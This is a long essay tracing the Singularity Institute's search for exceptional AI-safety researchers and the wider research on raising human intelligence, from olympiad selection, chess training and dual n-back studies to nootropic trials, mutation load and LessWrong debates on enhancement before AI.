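By 2003 the Singularity Institute was already looking for exceptional people to build its self-improving AI. Yudkowsky had written a page called "So You Want To Be a Seed AI Programmer" for anyone who hoped to join the team. jefftk (2017), in *Yudkowsky and MIRI*, quotes his warning that there might be few places for "nongeniuses", who would handle tasks that didn't require a deep understanding of AI. Yudkowsky was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful". He added that he had written much of the page to scare people away, because the people he would eventually hire needed only a hint.

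This was the "massive hunt" from his 1996 essay, without the brain scans. It might find people who could build a superintelligence or make one safe, if enough of them existed and wanted to do the work, but it could not produce a superintelligent person.

The Institute had little to offer them. Emerson (2004), in *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute*, told supporters that the search was a "top priority" and that the team had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky. He also sought $10,000 in matching funds towards a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky, and listed one-off gifts totalling $8,600 for March and April. Yudkowsky later told Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that he imagined something like a Manhattan Project on an island, with pay matching a hedge fund's.

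The page did scare people away, including some the Institute wanted. A machine-learning researcher told jefftk that a crank had clearly written it, and jefftk himself at first took it for a parody. By 2009 the Institute was trying to undo the effect. In *Call for new SIAI visiting fellows* (Salamon, 2009), Anna Salamon wrote that more than one brilliant person had not got in touch for fear of not being "good enough". "Well, who can blame them?" a reader answered, and complained of a document, apparently the same page, that "smacked of 'only the cool kids can play with us'". A warning of this kind selects for confidence as well as ability, and people who understand how hard a problem is may be the first to leave. When jefftk asked Yudkowsky about the page, he compared it to an old scientific paper whose author would no longer defend its conclusions.

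### Levels of talent

In September 2008 Yudkowsky explained why he set the standard so high. He wrote that the physicist E. T. Jaynes had a command of his subject that Yudkowsky had not reached and perhaps never could. He had also asked a colleague, Marcello Herreshoff, to name someone with substantially more native intelligence than Yudkowsky, and Herreshoff named the mathematician John Conway.

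Two days later, in *Above-Average AI Scientists* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he argued that people find it hard to tell apart levels of intelligence above their own. An eager volunteer, who Yudkowsky thought had no hope, had once told him that if someone with a master's degree in chemistry wasn't intelligent enough, Yudkowsky would have trouble finding anyone who was. He placed most people at conferences on artificial general intelligence above the average AI researcher, though one man who ran a funded project turned out to be a creationist. He placed them below the field's leading names, such as John McCarthy and Peter Norvig. He believed that researchers of that calibre had seen how difficult the problem was and moved to work they could finish.

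If Yudkowsky was right that it is hard to judge people above one's own level, he faced the same difficulty when recruiting. He also judged researchers partly by whether they shared his approach, since he faulted them for writing code before they had a precise theory.

People may not form a single ladder. *Mutable Levels Are Path-Dependent* raises the objection that they can form several different chains, each with its own order. Nielsen, in *Mathematical quickness and research in theoretical physics*, quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's view that a genius has an unusual combination of abilities, "none very special by itself". On that view, several people could supply the combination as a team if they could communicate well enough.

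A commenter on the 2008 post attacked the whole strategy. He argued that most innovation comes from gradual improvement, and that fifty people just able to earn a master's in chemistry contribute far more to it than one person of Yudkowsky's intelligence. He expected general AI to grow out of services such as Google search. Another reader replied that the best programmers and mathematicians might well be fifty times as productive as the weakest, and that four geniuses with 200 competent assistants would do better than six geniuses alone.

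The commenter was nearly right about how AI would develop. In 2017 Google researchers working on translation introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and large teams at several companies then improved it step by step. Yudkowsky had allowed for something similar. He thought a "mob" of researchers, sharing and accumulating lucky successes, might produce an AI over which nobody had precise control, though he did not fear the researchers individually. The outcome is therefore evidence that building AI doesn't require a tiny team of geniuses, but it leaves open whether making AI safe does.

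### Olympiad winners

When a reader of Salamon's call suggested recruiting from Google, Intel or IBM, Yudkowsky answered that this was "not nearly high-end enough". He wanted winners of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and of programming olympiads, along with a few older stars. He wrote that the professional skills he needed did not yet exist, so he looked for talent and speed of learning. A doctoral student who had met many olympiad competitors doubted that skill at small, well-defined problems carried over to research, where people must choose their own problems and connect different theories.

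Luke Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's director, turned the idea into a plan in *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (Muehlhauser, 2012). It called for mathematicians at "the IMO medal-winning level" who were also trustworthy, altruistic, hard-working, committed to reducing AI risk and unusually rational. They had to be trustworthy because most of the work would concern the design of powerful AI, which less careful people could misuse. Without commitment to the cause, a member might leave for Google or a hedge fund and take everything they knew with them. Muehlhauser conceded that the number of people on Earth who met all the requirements might be "very close to 0".

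The arithmetic supports him. About 550 students a year compete in the IMO and about half win medals, which gives roughly 275 medallists. Suppose the other five qualities occur independently. If half the medallists have each one, then

275 ÷ 2⁵ ≈ 9

medallists a year have them all. If only one in ten has each, the result is 275 ÷ 10⁵, or about one suitable person every 360 years. *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling*, a later LessWrong post, makes this argument in general form and recommends training as the alternative. Muehlhauser had planned to do both. He thought mathematical ability was more "fixed" than the other qualities, so the Institute would select for it, teach the recruits about rationality and AI risk, and give the best of them a three-month trial.

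Olympiad results predict achievement in mathematics. In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), the economists Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaulé traced the careers of people who competed in the IMO between 1981 and 2000. Each additional point on the 42-point scale was associated with 2.6 per cent more mathematical publications and 4.5 per cent more citations. Gold medallists were about fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as people with doctorates from the ten top departments. Contestants from poorer countries published considerably less than those from rich countries with the same score, so a recruiter could find ability that would otherwise go unused. One gold medallist, commenting on Muehlhauser's plan, said that in twenty years nobody had contacted him about a project that needed mathematical talent.

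Tests also miss talented people. In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman searched California's schools for gifted children. Minton's *Some thoughts on The Genius Myth* reviews a book in which Helen Lewis argues that such searches largely failed, because Terman rejected children who became outstanding scientists, while most of those he chose had much more modest careers. Two of the rejected children, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, won Nobel Prizes in physics. This is a serious failure for anyone who wants to find every future genius, but a recruiter who needs ten people can overlook many good candidates as long as enough of those who pass are good.

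Muehlhauser also wanted to reach people while they were young. *Reaching young math/compsci talent* (Muehlhauser, 2012) describes plans for a $30,000 summer programme for mathematically gifted high-school students, and for sending university departments the opening chapters of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. He believed young people were more open to radical ideas and better at inventing mathematics. A reader cited a 1988 review by the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, who found that mathematicians' output peaks around age thirty and later falls to less than a quarter of its maximum. But the average quality of each contribution does not change with age. A small team that needs a few deep ideas therefore has less reason to prefer the young than one that needs many papers.

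People disagreed about whether mathematicians were the right people to recruit. At an October 2013 meeting, transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Muehlhauser said he wanted "literally the smartest people in the world" to work on both the technical problems and the strategy. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt replied that people have different skills, and that he was not sure mathematicians had the best ones for this work. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, asked about systems whose internal workings nobody understands, such as a visual system that Google might build. The leading AI systems turned out to be like this. Developers improved them mostly through large experiments and engineering, which supports Steinhardt's doubt.

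Paul Christiano's career supports both sides. Christiano, an IMO silver medallist, was a research associate of the Institute in 2012. In 2017 he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour, which became a standard way to make language models follow instructions. An olympiad medallist had helped produce an important safety technique, but he did so outside the Institute and by experiment. Christiano called himself "a very marginal IMO medalist" and thought most people like him had no medal, though he argued that contests produce fewer false positives than almost any other early sign of ability.

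### A family experiment in chess

László Polgár, a Hungarian educational psychologist, believed that any healthy child could become a genius with early, specialised education, whereas Muehlhauser thought ability was largely fixed. Before he had children, Polgár looked for a wife who would help him prove it. He and Klara Polgár taught their three daughters at home and settled on chess, where ratings make progress easy to measure. Susan, born in 1969, became a grandmaster and women's world champion. Sofia became an international master, one rank below grandmaster. Judit became a grandmaster at fifteen, younger than anyone before her, and later ranked eighth in the world.

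This is strong evidence that intensive early teaching can help to produce world-class players, and that the scarcity of women at the top of chess was not due to a fixed limit. It does not show that any child would have done as well, because the sisters also shared their parents' genes and the experiment had no control group. Carlin Flora (2005) reported in *Psychology Today* that a Dutch billionaire offered to help the Polgárs adopt three boys and repeat the experiment, but Klara talked her husband out of it. Repeating it with adopted children would have separated the effect of the teaching from that of the parents' genes.

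The three sisters reached different levels even though they had the same teachers and an early start. Other players differ far more in how much they gain from practice. Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli (2007) studied chess players in Buenos Aires and found that one had needed about 3,000 hours to reach master level and another more than 23,000.

Chess also has a scale that extends beyond the human range. On the Elo system, a player rated *d* points below an opponent can expect to score

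1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. Judit Polgár's highest rating was 2735, and the highest any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. At those ratings she would score about 30 points in a hundred games against him. The best chess programs have ratings above 3,600 on lists based on games between computers. If the two scales matched, which they do only roughly, Carlsen would score fewer than two points in a hundred games against such a program. The most celebrated training experiment thus brought one child of three near the top of the human range, and the programs that passed it are superhuman at nothing except chess.

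### Training working memory

A narrow skill like chess is different from general mental ability, which psychologists infer from the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. *Intelligence matters more than you think for career success* quotes a description of it as "the ability to deal with cognitive complexity". A simple model treats a person's score on test *i* as

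score = *a* × *g* + *s*

where *g* is general ability, *a* is how heavily the test draws on it, and *s* is skill at that particular test. Practice can raise *s* on one test and leave every other score where it was. Only a rise in *g* would improve performance on many tests that the person has not practised.

An experiment by Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon (1980) shows how much practice can improve a skill. A student listened to random digits and at first could repeat about seven. After more than 230 hours of practice, he could repeat 79. He was a keen runner and had learned to group the digits and remember many of the groups as running times. When he was tested on letters instead, he could repeat about six.

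In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported a more general improvement. About half of their roughly 70 young adults practised a task called the dual n-back for about 25 minutes a day over 8 to 19 days. Every three seconds, a square appears in a new position on a screen while a voice reads out a letter. The player must notice when the position or the letter matches the one from *n* steps earlier, and *n* rises as they improve. This strains working memory, which holds information in mind while a person uses it. Everyone took a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, before and after the training period. The trained group improved by 0.65 standard deviations, and the untrained group, which had only taken the test before, improved by 0.25. The difference is equivalent to about six IQ points, and people who trained for longer gained more.

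David Moody (2009) pointed out weaknesses in the testing. The groups that gained most took a test whose problems get harder as it goes on, but Jaeggi's team gave them ten minutes instead of the usual 45. Few people would have reached the hard problems, so the participants may only have become quicker at easy ones. The untrained group also had no substitute activity, so the trained groups' higher expectations or greater effort could have produced part of the gain.

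Thomas Redick and colleagues (2013) gave a comparison group a different task to practise for the same number of sessions. Both groups improved at the task they practised, but the n-back group did not improve on any of the tests of general ability. Later meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, mostly agree. Jacky Au and colleagues (2015) combined 20 studies of n-back training and found an average gain of 0.24 SD, or three to four IQ points. But Michael Dougherty and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the same studies and found that the gain depended on comparisons with people who had done nothing. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Charles Hulme (2016) examined 87 publications on working-memory training of all kinds. They found that people improved on similar memory tasks, but found no convincing evidence that they improved in reasoning, reading or arithmetic when the comparison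 group had also done some training.

If Jaeggi's six-point gain had been real and lasting, it would have been valuable to millions of people. But it would have moved an average person only to about the 66th percentile, and nothing in the experiment suggested that more training would make anyone smarter than the most intelligent people alive.

### Tutoring

Schools teach knowledge and skills directly, and this teaching produces real gains. The psychologist Benjamin Bloom made the best-known claim for such gains in *The 2 Sigma Problem* (1984). Two of his doctoral students had assigned schoolchildren either to ordinary classes of about thirty or to tutors, who taught them singly or in groups of two or three. The children studied probability or map-making for about three weeks. The average tutored child finished two standard deviations (the "2 sigma" of the title) above the average child in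 the ordinary classes, ahead of 98 per cent of the children in those classes.

Later researchers found much smaller effects. Kurt VanLehn (2011) reviewed experiments with human tutors and put the average gain at 0.79 SD. He noted that Bloom's tutors had required pupils to score higher before moving on, so part of their gain may have come from the stricter standard. Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan (2020) combined 96 randomised trials of school tutoring programmes and found an average gain of 0.37 SD. Matthew Kraft, Beth Schueler and Grace Falken (2024) found that effects were a third to a half as large in trials resembling a large American programme aimed at standardised tests.

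The gain of two standard deviations that Bloom reported was also narrower than a gain of 30 IQ points, which would show up on problems that nobody had taught. The tests covered what the children had just studied, and few of them would have known much about map-making beforehand. Tutoring could still help an exceptional recruit learn a field sooner, which would matter to anyone who, like Yudkowsky in 2006, worried about how long even augmented geniuses would need to study.

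### Rationality as a craft

Yudkowsky had dismissed mental self-improvement in 1996, but he took nearly the opposite position in a series of LessWrong essays in spring 2009. He compared rationality to a martial art, but people who wanted to think well had mostly books rather than the kind of schools martial artists had, with teachers, exercises and contests. He thought a systematic craft of rationality might accomplish far more than anyone had yet seen.

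He also saw that such a school could deceive itself, just as martial arts students who never fight outsiders can go on believing in techniques that don't work. In *3 Levels of Rationality Verification*, he therefore asked for tests of three strengths. A school needed some real-world test to keep its reputation honest. Researchers needed measurements good enough to compare teaching methods. An institution that awarded qualifications needed tests that students could not cheat on. A survey of students' happiness might help compare methods, but would be useless for awarding qualifications because students could lie.

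The Singularity Institute had its own reason to want such evidence. Its staff claimed to be good at reaching sound conclusions on difficult questions, and outsiders had little way to check. According to interview notes published by Open Philanthropy (2011), one proposal was to have a panel of recognised experts sort out the research on subjects such as nutrition. The results would be useful and would also show that "skill at making sense of the world" exists.

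In 2012 the Institute spun off the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught workshops lasting about four days. Participants practised techniques such as tying an action to a specific cue chosen in advance, or imagining that a plan had failed and asking why. CFAR taught habits and did not claim to raise IQ. It aimed to develop the judgement a person would need to make a superintelligence safe.

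CFAR's main evidence came from a follow-up study of people who attended workshops in 2014 and 2015. More than a hundred answered questions before a workshop and again about a year later. On average, their satisfaction with life rose by about 0.17 standard deviations, and they reported being emotionally steadier and more effective in pursuing their projects. But CFAR acknowledged that it had no control group. People may sign up for a workshop when they are unhappy with their lives, and many would feel better a year later anyway. Participants had also spent several days and often thousands of dollars, which gave them a reason to notice improvements. By Yudkowsky's own standard, a survey could be good enough to compare teaching methods, but CFAR had no other method to compare with. The study also relied on self-reports, so it left open whether participants reasoned better about hard questions.

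In December 2016 Salamon announced that CFAR would concentrate on improving the thinking of people who might help to reduce the risk from AI.

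## 2008–2011: The evolutionary objection restated and tested

Algernon's Law remained an objection to changing the brain with drugs, surgery or genetic modification, though not to training, which works with the brain a person already has. Yudkowsky had described ways around the law in 1996 but gave no procedure for deciding whether a particular proposal qualified. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) supplied one in *The Wisdom of Nature*. For any proposed enhancement, they asked why humans had not already evolved to be that way, a question they called the "evolutionary optimality challenge".

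### Three acceptable answers

They accepted three kinds of answer. The balance of advantages and disadvantages may have changed since people lived as hunter-gatherers, people may want something other than as many descendants as possible, or evolution may have had no way to produce the trait. They argued that if none of these applies, the enhancement will probably fail or do harm.

Energy is Bostrom and Sandberg's clearest example of a changed balance. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and in newborns about 60 per cent. A brain that used a tenth more energy could once have meant starvation, but someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day would now need only 40 more, less than half a banana. A drug that increased mental energy and required only those extra calories would pass the test, though they did not claim that anyone had found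 one.

Similarly, Caesarean sections have partly removed the limit on head size at birth, which Yudkowsky had mentioned in 1997. But larger brains would probably raise intelligence only modestly. Bostrom and Sandberg cited a correlation of 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability. If the correlation were entirely causal, a brain one standard deviation larger than average would add about 5 IQ points. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) combined 88 studies and found a correlation of 0.24, which would reduce the gain to less than 4 points.

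Modern life also requires different abilities than hunter-gatherer life did. Hunter-gatherers had to notice predators at the edge of their vision but had little need to concentrate on a page for hours. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021), Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe suggested that fairly minor changes to the brain might greatly improve formal mathematics, though perhaps by weakening the areas that handle smells or landmarks. This is a mild version of Yudkowsky's Specialist, in which most people could do without the abilities they lost.

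To illustrate the difference between human goals and reproductive success, Bostrom and Sandberg imagined a drug that makes people more compassionate. Our bodies could presumably have evolved to make a similar substance, so extra compassion probably left our ancestors with fewer descendants. Compassionate people might have spared enemies who came back to attack them, or helped strangers who never repaid them. Society may still want more of that behaviour. The same could be true of the concern for others that someone would need to make a superintelligence safe.

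Bowling had argued in 1997 that his genes' fitness was not his problem. Bostrom and Sandberg agreed in principle but required anyone who gives this answer to explain how the enhancement would have reduced reproduction. If nobody can, the unknown drawback may be a serious medical side effect.

Evolution cannot produce some enhancements, such as a silicon chip beside the neurons, because no living cell could build one. It can also get stuck with a gene that has both good and bad effects. One variant of the gene APOE raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but reduces childhood diarrhoea and may protect the developing brain. A designer could try to keep the benefits without the added risk.

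Time is another limit, as Finney had argued. Suppose each copy of a variant gives its carrier a fraction *s* more surviving children. To spread from one in 10,000 copies of the gene to half of them, the variant needs about

9.2 ÷ *s* generations.

A mutation with a 10 per cent advantage takes 92 generations, or about 2,300 years, to spread. One with a 0.1 per cent advantage takes 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years, which is most of the time our species has existed. Bostrom and Sandberg gave these figures for a recessive mutation, which helps only people with two copies, but they fit a mutation that helps with a single copy. A recessive one would take about a thousand times longer, because almost nobody has two copies of a rare variant. Finney's objection is therefore strong for small improvements but not for large, simple ones.

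Their evidence that the brain's evolution is unfinished was weaker. They cited variants of two brain-development genes that seemed to have spread recently. Nitzan Mekel-Bobrov and colleagues (2007), some of whom had discovered this pattern, tested more than 2,000 people and found no link between the variants and intelligence.

A plausible story about life on the savannah is easy to invent, so a proposal can pass this test without being any good. Bostrom and Sandberg accepted that a good answer removes only one reason for doubt, and that clinical trials must still show whether an enhancement works. The test is most useful for deciding which trials are worth running and how hard to look for hidden drawbacks.

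### Trade-offs inside the mind

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who researches supplements and often tries them on himself, applied the test to drugs in "The Algernon Argument", which the *‘nootropic’ directory* on his website dates to 2010. He compared the objection to the theory that financial markets are efficient. Just as an investor who sees apparent free money should ask why nobody has already taken it, someone offered a pill for intelligence should ask why the body does not already make the active ingredient.

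Modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, is hard to evaluate because the purpose of sleep is not fully understood. Sleeping less does little harm today if people sleep mainly to save energy and stay out of danger in the dark, but every extra hour awake does harm if sleep also stores memories or repairs the brain. Bostrom and Sandberg had advised caution about modafinil and caffeine for the same reason.

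The best examples of a hidden drawback come from single genes. In 1999 researchers made mice learn faster by increasing the activity of the gene NR2B in the forebrain, a result Bradbury had used against Leitl. Feng Wei and colleagues (2001) found that such mice were also more sensitive to lasting pain. Sanjay Sisodiya and colleagues (2007) studied a family with a rare mutation in the gene RIMS1. Members with the mutation did unusually well on tests of verbal ability, but the mutation also made them lose their sight. Both cases fit Algernon's Law well, though the family was too small to show how large the mental benefit was.

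In 2011 the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig published a paper called "Why Aren't We Smarter Already?", which explained why such costs should be common. They began with a trade-off within a single task. Someone working on a problem has to decide how long to persist with one approach before trying another. Let *F*(*t*) be the total progress after *t* seconds on one approach, and let *T* be the time it takes to switch. The best moment to stop is when the rate of progress falls to the average rate, including switching time:

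*F*′(*t*) = *F*(*t*) ÷ (*t* + *T*).

In their illustration, *F*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−0.6*t*) and switching takes five seconds, so the best time to persist is about 2.9 seconds. A drug that doubles persistence would make a person who used to give up after half that time about 16 per cent more productive, and one who already persisted for the best time about 14 per cent less productive. The same dose can therefore help a distractible person and harm someone who concentrates well.

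Hills and Hertwig cited experiments that seemed to show this pattern. In one, modafinil helped only participants with lower IQs. In another, amphetamine raised the scores of people who did badly on a word puzzle and lowered the scores of those who did well. The pattern could also arise because high scorers have less room to improve on an easy test, and because people who did well partly by luck tend to do worse next time with or without a drug.

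Slate Star Codex's *Cognitive Enhancers* (2018) discusses a similar trade-off in learning, between adapting quickly to change and not overreacting to noise. In one experiment, participants had to notice when the meaning of some arrows changed. Galantamine, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, made them adapt slightly faster, though the data were noisy. The researchers suggested that the brain chemical it boosts controls the "learning rate", or how far each new experience changes what a person expects. In a simple model, people who correct their estimate by 10 per cent of each error need about seven trials to get halfway to a new value. Correcting by 20 per cent reduces this to about three trials, but when nothing has changed, random noise makes the variance of their estimates about twice as large.

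Hills and Hertwig also described trade-offs between abilities. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man, Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit. Shereshevskii had trouble remembering faces because he noticed how much each one changed with every expression. If evolution has found the best balance between two such abilities, and each brings diminishing returns, then the gain from improving one further is smaller than the loss from weakening the other.

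That argument is much stronger against large changes than small ones. Near the best balance, the net loss grows roughly with the square of the change, so a change one-tenth as large causes about one-hundredth of the loss. The argument also assumes that both abilities matter as much now as they did to our ancestors, but a mathematician, for example, might accept Shereshevskii's trouble with faces in exchange for his memory.

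Some readers took the paper as a case against enhancement, including whoever started the LessWrong discussion *Humans shouldn't make themselves smarter*. A commenter there sent Bostrom's paper to the main author, who replied that the two arguments were "quite similar". According to both, enhancement was possible, but only for people who understood the constraints.

### What stimulants do for healthy people

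In 1997 Yudkowsky had imagined a drug related to cocaine, neither addictive nor pleasurable, that would let programmers work frantic sixteen-hour days for years without burning out. Real stimulants help tired people stay alert, but they do little to improve the thinking of healthy, rested people.

Carl Roberts and colleagues (2020) combined 47 experiments in which healthy adults took a drug or a placebo and then did mental tests. They measured the effects in standard deviations:

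| Drug | Average effect on all tests | Largest effect on one kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate (Ritalin) | 0.21 | 0.43, recalling information |
| Modafinil | 0.12 | 0.28, updating memory |
| Dextroamphetamine | none detected | none detected |

An effect of 0.21 would move an average person to about the 58th percentile. In a separate analysis of stimulants, Irena Ilieva, Cayce Hook and Martha Farah (2015) found similarly small benefits for self-control and working memory. They found a larger benefit, 0.45, for remembering material after a delay, which could help a student before an exam. But these tests measure particular skills while the drug is active, so the gains do not show that anyone's general intelligence has risen.

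People who take stimulants may also overestimate how much they help. Ilieva, Joseph Boland and Farah (2013) gave 46 healthy young adults Adderall, a mixture of amphetamines, in one session and a placebo in another. The drug had little effect on their test scores, but they believed they had done better with it than with the placebo.

Simple tests may not reveal much about how people handle hard problems. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) therefore used the knapsack problem, in which people choose among items with different values and weights to pack the greatest value without exceeding a weight limit. Forty healthy adults tried several of these puzzles after taking methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo on different days. On the drugs they spent more time and made more moves, but each move achieved less. They were about as likely to find the best solution as on the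 placebo, but they packed less value on average. People who were above average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs.

This is nearly the opposite of what a recruiter of exceptional researchers would want, but it only partly supports Hills and Hertwig. Although the strongest performers did suffer most, Bowman's team attributed this to a more random search, not to excessive persistence with one approach. Single doses in a laboratory also cannot show how months of extra motivation might affect someone who struggles to start work.

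The weak results fit Algernon's Law but do not prove it. Companies develop most of these drugs to treat illness, and there may be no drug for general intelligence simply because nobody understands the brain well enough to design one.

Much larger gains come from correcting deficiencies. Ming Qian and colleagues (2005) combined Chinese studies of iodine, which the body needs to make thyroid hormones, and found that children in severely deficient areas scored about 12 IQ points lower than children who got enough. Iodised salt can prevent most of that loss very cheaply. This gain is consistent with the law, because evolution cannot put iodine into soil that lacks it. The finding also suggests looking for other faults to repair before trying to improve a healthy brain.

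### Harmful variants that selection has not removed

Many such faults may be genetic. Under Algernon's Law, the human brain is a design at a local optimum, but no individual has exactly that design. Every child is born with new mutations, and natural selection takes many generations to remove the slightly harmful ones.

The balance between the two processes determines how many a typical person carries. Suppose each child has *U* new harmful mutations, and each one reduces a carrier's number of surviving children by a fraction *s*. If people carry *n* of them on average, selection removes about *n* × *s* per person in each generation. The number stops growing when removals equal arrivals:

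*n* × *s* = *U*, so *n* = *U* ÷ *s*.

If each child has one new harmful mutation and each mutation reduces reproductive success by 0.1 per cent, the average person carries 1,000 of them. If each reduced it by 10 per cent, the average would be only 10. Selection therefore leaves many mutations with small effects and very few with large ones. When the reduction is far below 0.1 per cent, chance has more influence than selection, and a harmful variant can become common.

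Lars Penke, Jaap Denissen and Geoffrey Miller (2007) argued that this balance explains why people still differ genetically in intelligence. So many genes affect the brain that some are always slightly damaged, and people with less damage tend to be more intelligent. Selection keeps harmful variants from spreading, so most of them should be rare. In line with this, W. David Hill and colleagues (2018) found, in about 20,000 members of Scottish families, that variants missed by standard genetic tests, many of them probably rare, accounted for more than half of the genetic differences in intelligence. Chia-Yen Chen and colleagues (2023) identified eight genes in which rare variants had large effects on adults' mental abilities.

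This weakens the evolutionary objection to genetic enhancement. Someone who replaces a slightly harmful variant with the usual version does not need to outdo evolution, since most people already have the usual version and live with it safely. The answer to Bostrom and Sandberg's question here is that new mutations arrive faster than selection can remove old ones. Yudkowsky's later worry, that each part of the brain is adapted to the state of the others, also has less force. Sexual reproduction reshuffles these variants every generation, so the usual versions have already worked alongside many different sets of genes.

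Some variants that lower intelligence may also have benefits. Jeanne Savage and colleagues (2018) looked for genetic links between intelligence and other traits in data from about 270,000 people. Variants associated with higher intelligence tended to go with longer life and a lower risk of schizophrenia, Alzheimer's disease and attention disorders, but with a somewhat higher risk of autism. If trade-offs caused most of the differences in intelligence between people, higher intelligence should be linked to more harms than this. These links are averages, though, and do not guarantee that any particular variant is safe to change.

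Nobody has ever lived without harmful variants, so it is also unknown whether the benefits of removing them would keep adding up. People with a few dozen fewer than average already exist, but a person with none would be as untested as any new design.

### What remains of the law

The law is still a good reason to doubt claims that a single, simple change can make healthy people much more intelligent without drawbacks. The cases of the mice and the family with the RIMS1 mutation are consistent with the law.

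But the law sets no upper limit on human intelligence. It hardly applies to devices that no cell could build, and it is a weak objection to making many small genetic changes together, so the later proposals to select embryos could largely avoid it. The evolutionary argument alone also implies that minor enhancements should be much easier than major ones. *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification*, a later LessWrong post, argues that in practice they have not been, because the main difficulty is finding a good reason to believe that a method will raise general intelligence at all. The drug trials support that view. Natural differences between people provide such a reason for genetic methods, but those differences involve thousands of genes, and in 2011 researchers could not yet say which.

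## 2009–2013: Should smarter people come before AI? The debate on LessWrong

By 2009 much of the debate had moved to LessWrong, where readers asked whether humanity would be more likely to survive the arrival of AI if someone found a way to make people more intelligent. They could discuss this without knowing which genes mattered. In 1999 the Extropians had argued over enhancement and AI as rival ways to reach superintelligence. Ten years later unfriendly AI was the main worry, and the argument was about which technology should arrive first.

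### Making everyone smarter

In 2009 a contributor writing as Roko proposed raising the intelligence of the whole population to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some equally permanent disaster. He had ordinary citizens in mind more than scientists, because their better judgement would improve politics. He was open to drugs, better nutrition or magnetic brain stimulation, as long as many people would use them. He preferred this to teaching everyone to reason well, because he thought most people hate learning but might take a pill that made them smarter and therefore richer.

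Readers pointed out that no such pill existed. Iodised salt was the closest thing to one, and the Oxford blog Practical Ethics estimated that each IQ point is worth at least 1 per cent of a person's income. But most people who lack iodine live far from where engineers build AI.

Several readers objected that smarter people would also be better at building dangerous things, such as AI or an engineered virus. One argued that the worst risks come from fairly intelligent, well-meaning people, and that Roko's plan would produce more such people. Another thought that attack is generally easier than defence, so an equal gain in ability on both sides would favour the attacker. Someone replied that people who are able to attack won't necessarily do so, and that smarter people are probably less likely to start a war that would destroy them too.

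The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu had published an academic version of the objection in 2008. They argued that enhancement would speed up the growth of knowledge, which would let ever smaller groups do ever greater harm, and that people therefore also needed moral enhancement. Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good* replies with two trends. Americans gained about 22 IQ points between 1932 and 2002, and the average number of international conflicts under way each year fell from six in the 1950s to less than one after 2000. But the same seventy years included the deadliest war in history and the invention of nuclear weapons, and the damage a few people could do, which was Persson and Savulescu's concern, grew enormously.

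A reader asked Roko's critics whether they would like people to be less intelligent, if more intelligence was so dangerous. The question applied the reversal test, which Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord had proposed in 2006. Under this test, anyone who opposes both raising and lowering some quantity has to explain why its present level is the best one. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), a recent defence of human intelligence amplification (HIA), uses the same test and calls it a "three-line proof", though it adds that this isn't really a proof.

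Critics could answer the reversal test in two ways. They could argue that society has adapted to people as they are, so a sudden change in either direction would do harm until it adapted again. Or they could accept the reversal and argue that less intelligent people might make the same mistakes more slowly, and that a slower approach to AI might be safer. The test persuades only people who find the second answer absurd, and people who want to delay AI have no reason to find it absurd.

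Another objection was that the brain is not designed for upgrades, so a change that raised intelligence would probably damage people's values. Someone replied that a gain of one standard deviation would not do this. Ordinary human variation supports the reply, since people with an IQ of 115 do not have alien values, but it provides little evidence about the effects of surgery or about minds beyond the human range.

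Roko then looked for evidence that intelligence improves judgement. He cited correlations between average IQ and atheism across 137 countries, and between test scores and the quality of government in American states. Readers objected that the first correlation mostly reflects the difference between rich and poor countries, and that good state governments run good schools, which raise test scores. The best evidence he cited supported him only in part. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West had found in 2008 that more intelligent people avoid some common errors of reasoning but are just as prone to many others.

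### Two thresholds

Dai was more interested in the people who would build the AI. In *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (Dai, 2011), he assumed that humanity would eventually want a Friendly superintelligence, because otherwise an unfriendly one would appear or civilisation would collapse. He argued that building a Friendly AI required some minimum level of intelligence. Humans seemed "just barely smart enough" to build an unfriendly one, and it would be a surprising coincidence if a Friendly one required the same minimum.

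If building a Friendly AI took ten people with an IQ of 200, for example, it would be pointless to try before there were smarter people. On a bell curve, only about one person in 76 billion has an IQ that high, so probably nobody alive does. Dai therefore suggested investing in cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people with IQs of 180 and above (the bell curve predicts about 400 today), while trying to delay all significant work on AI until the children had grown up. He also mentioned drugs, brain surgery and whole brain emulation, the later name for uploading.

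Dai thought that the risk of building an unfriendly AI by accident first rises with the builders' intelligence and then falls, because people of low ability cannot build an AI at all and people of very high ability would avoid the mistake. This is a problem for his own plan. If humans have only just become able to build an unfriendly AI, a modest enhancement would increase the risk. Enhancement would have to be large enough to carry researchers past the peak, or AI would have to be delayed until it was.

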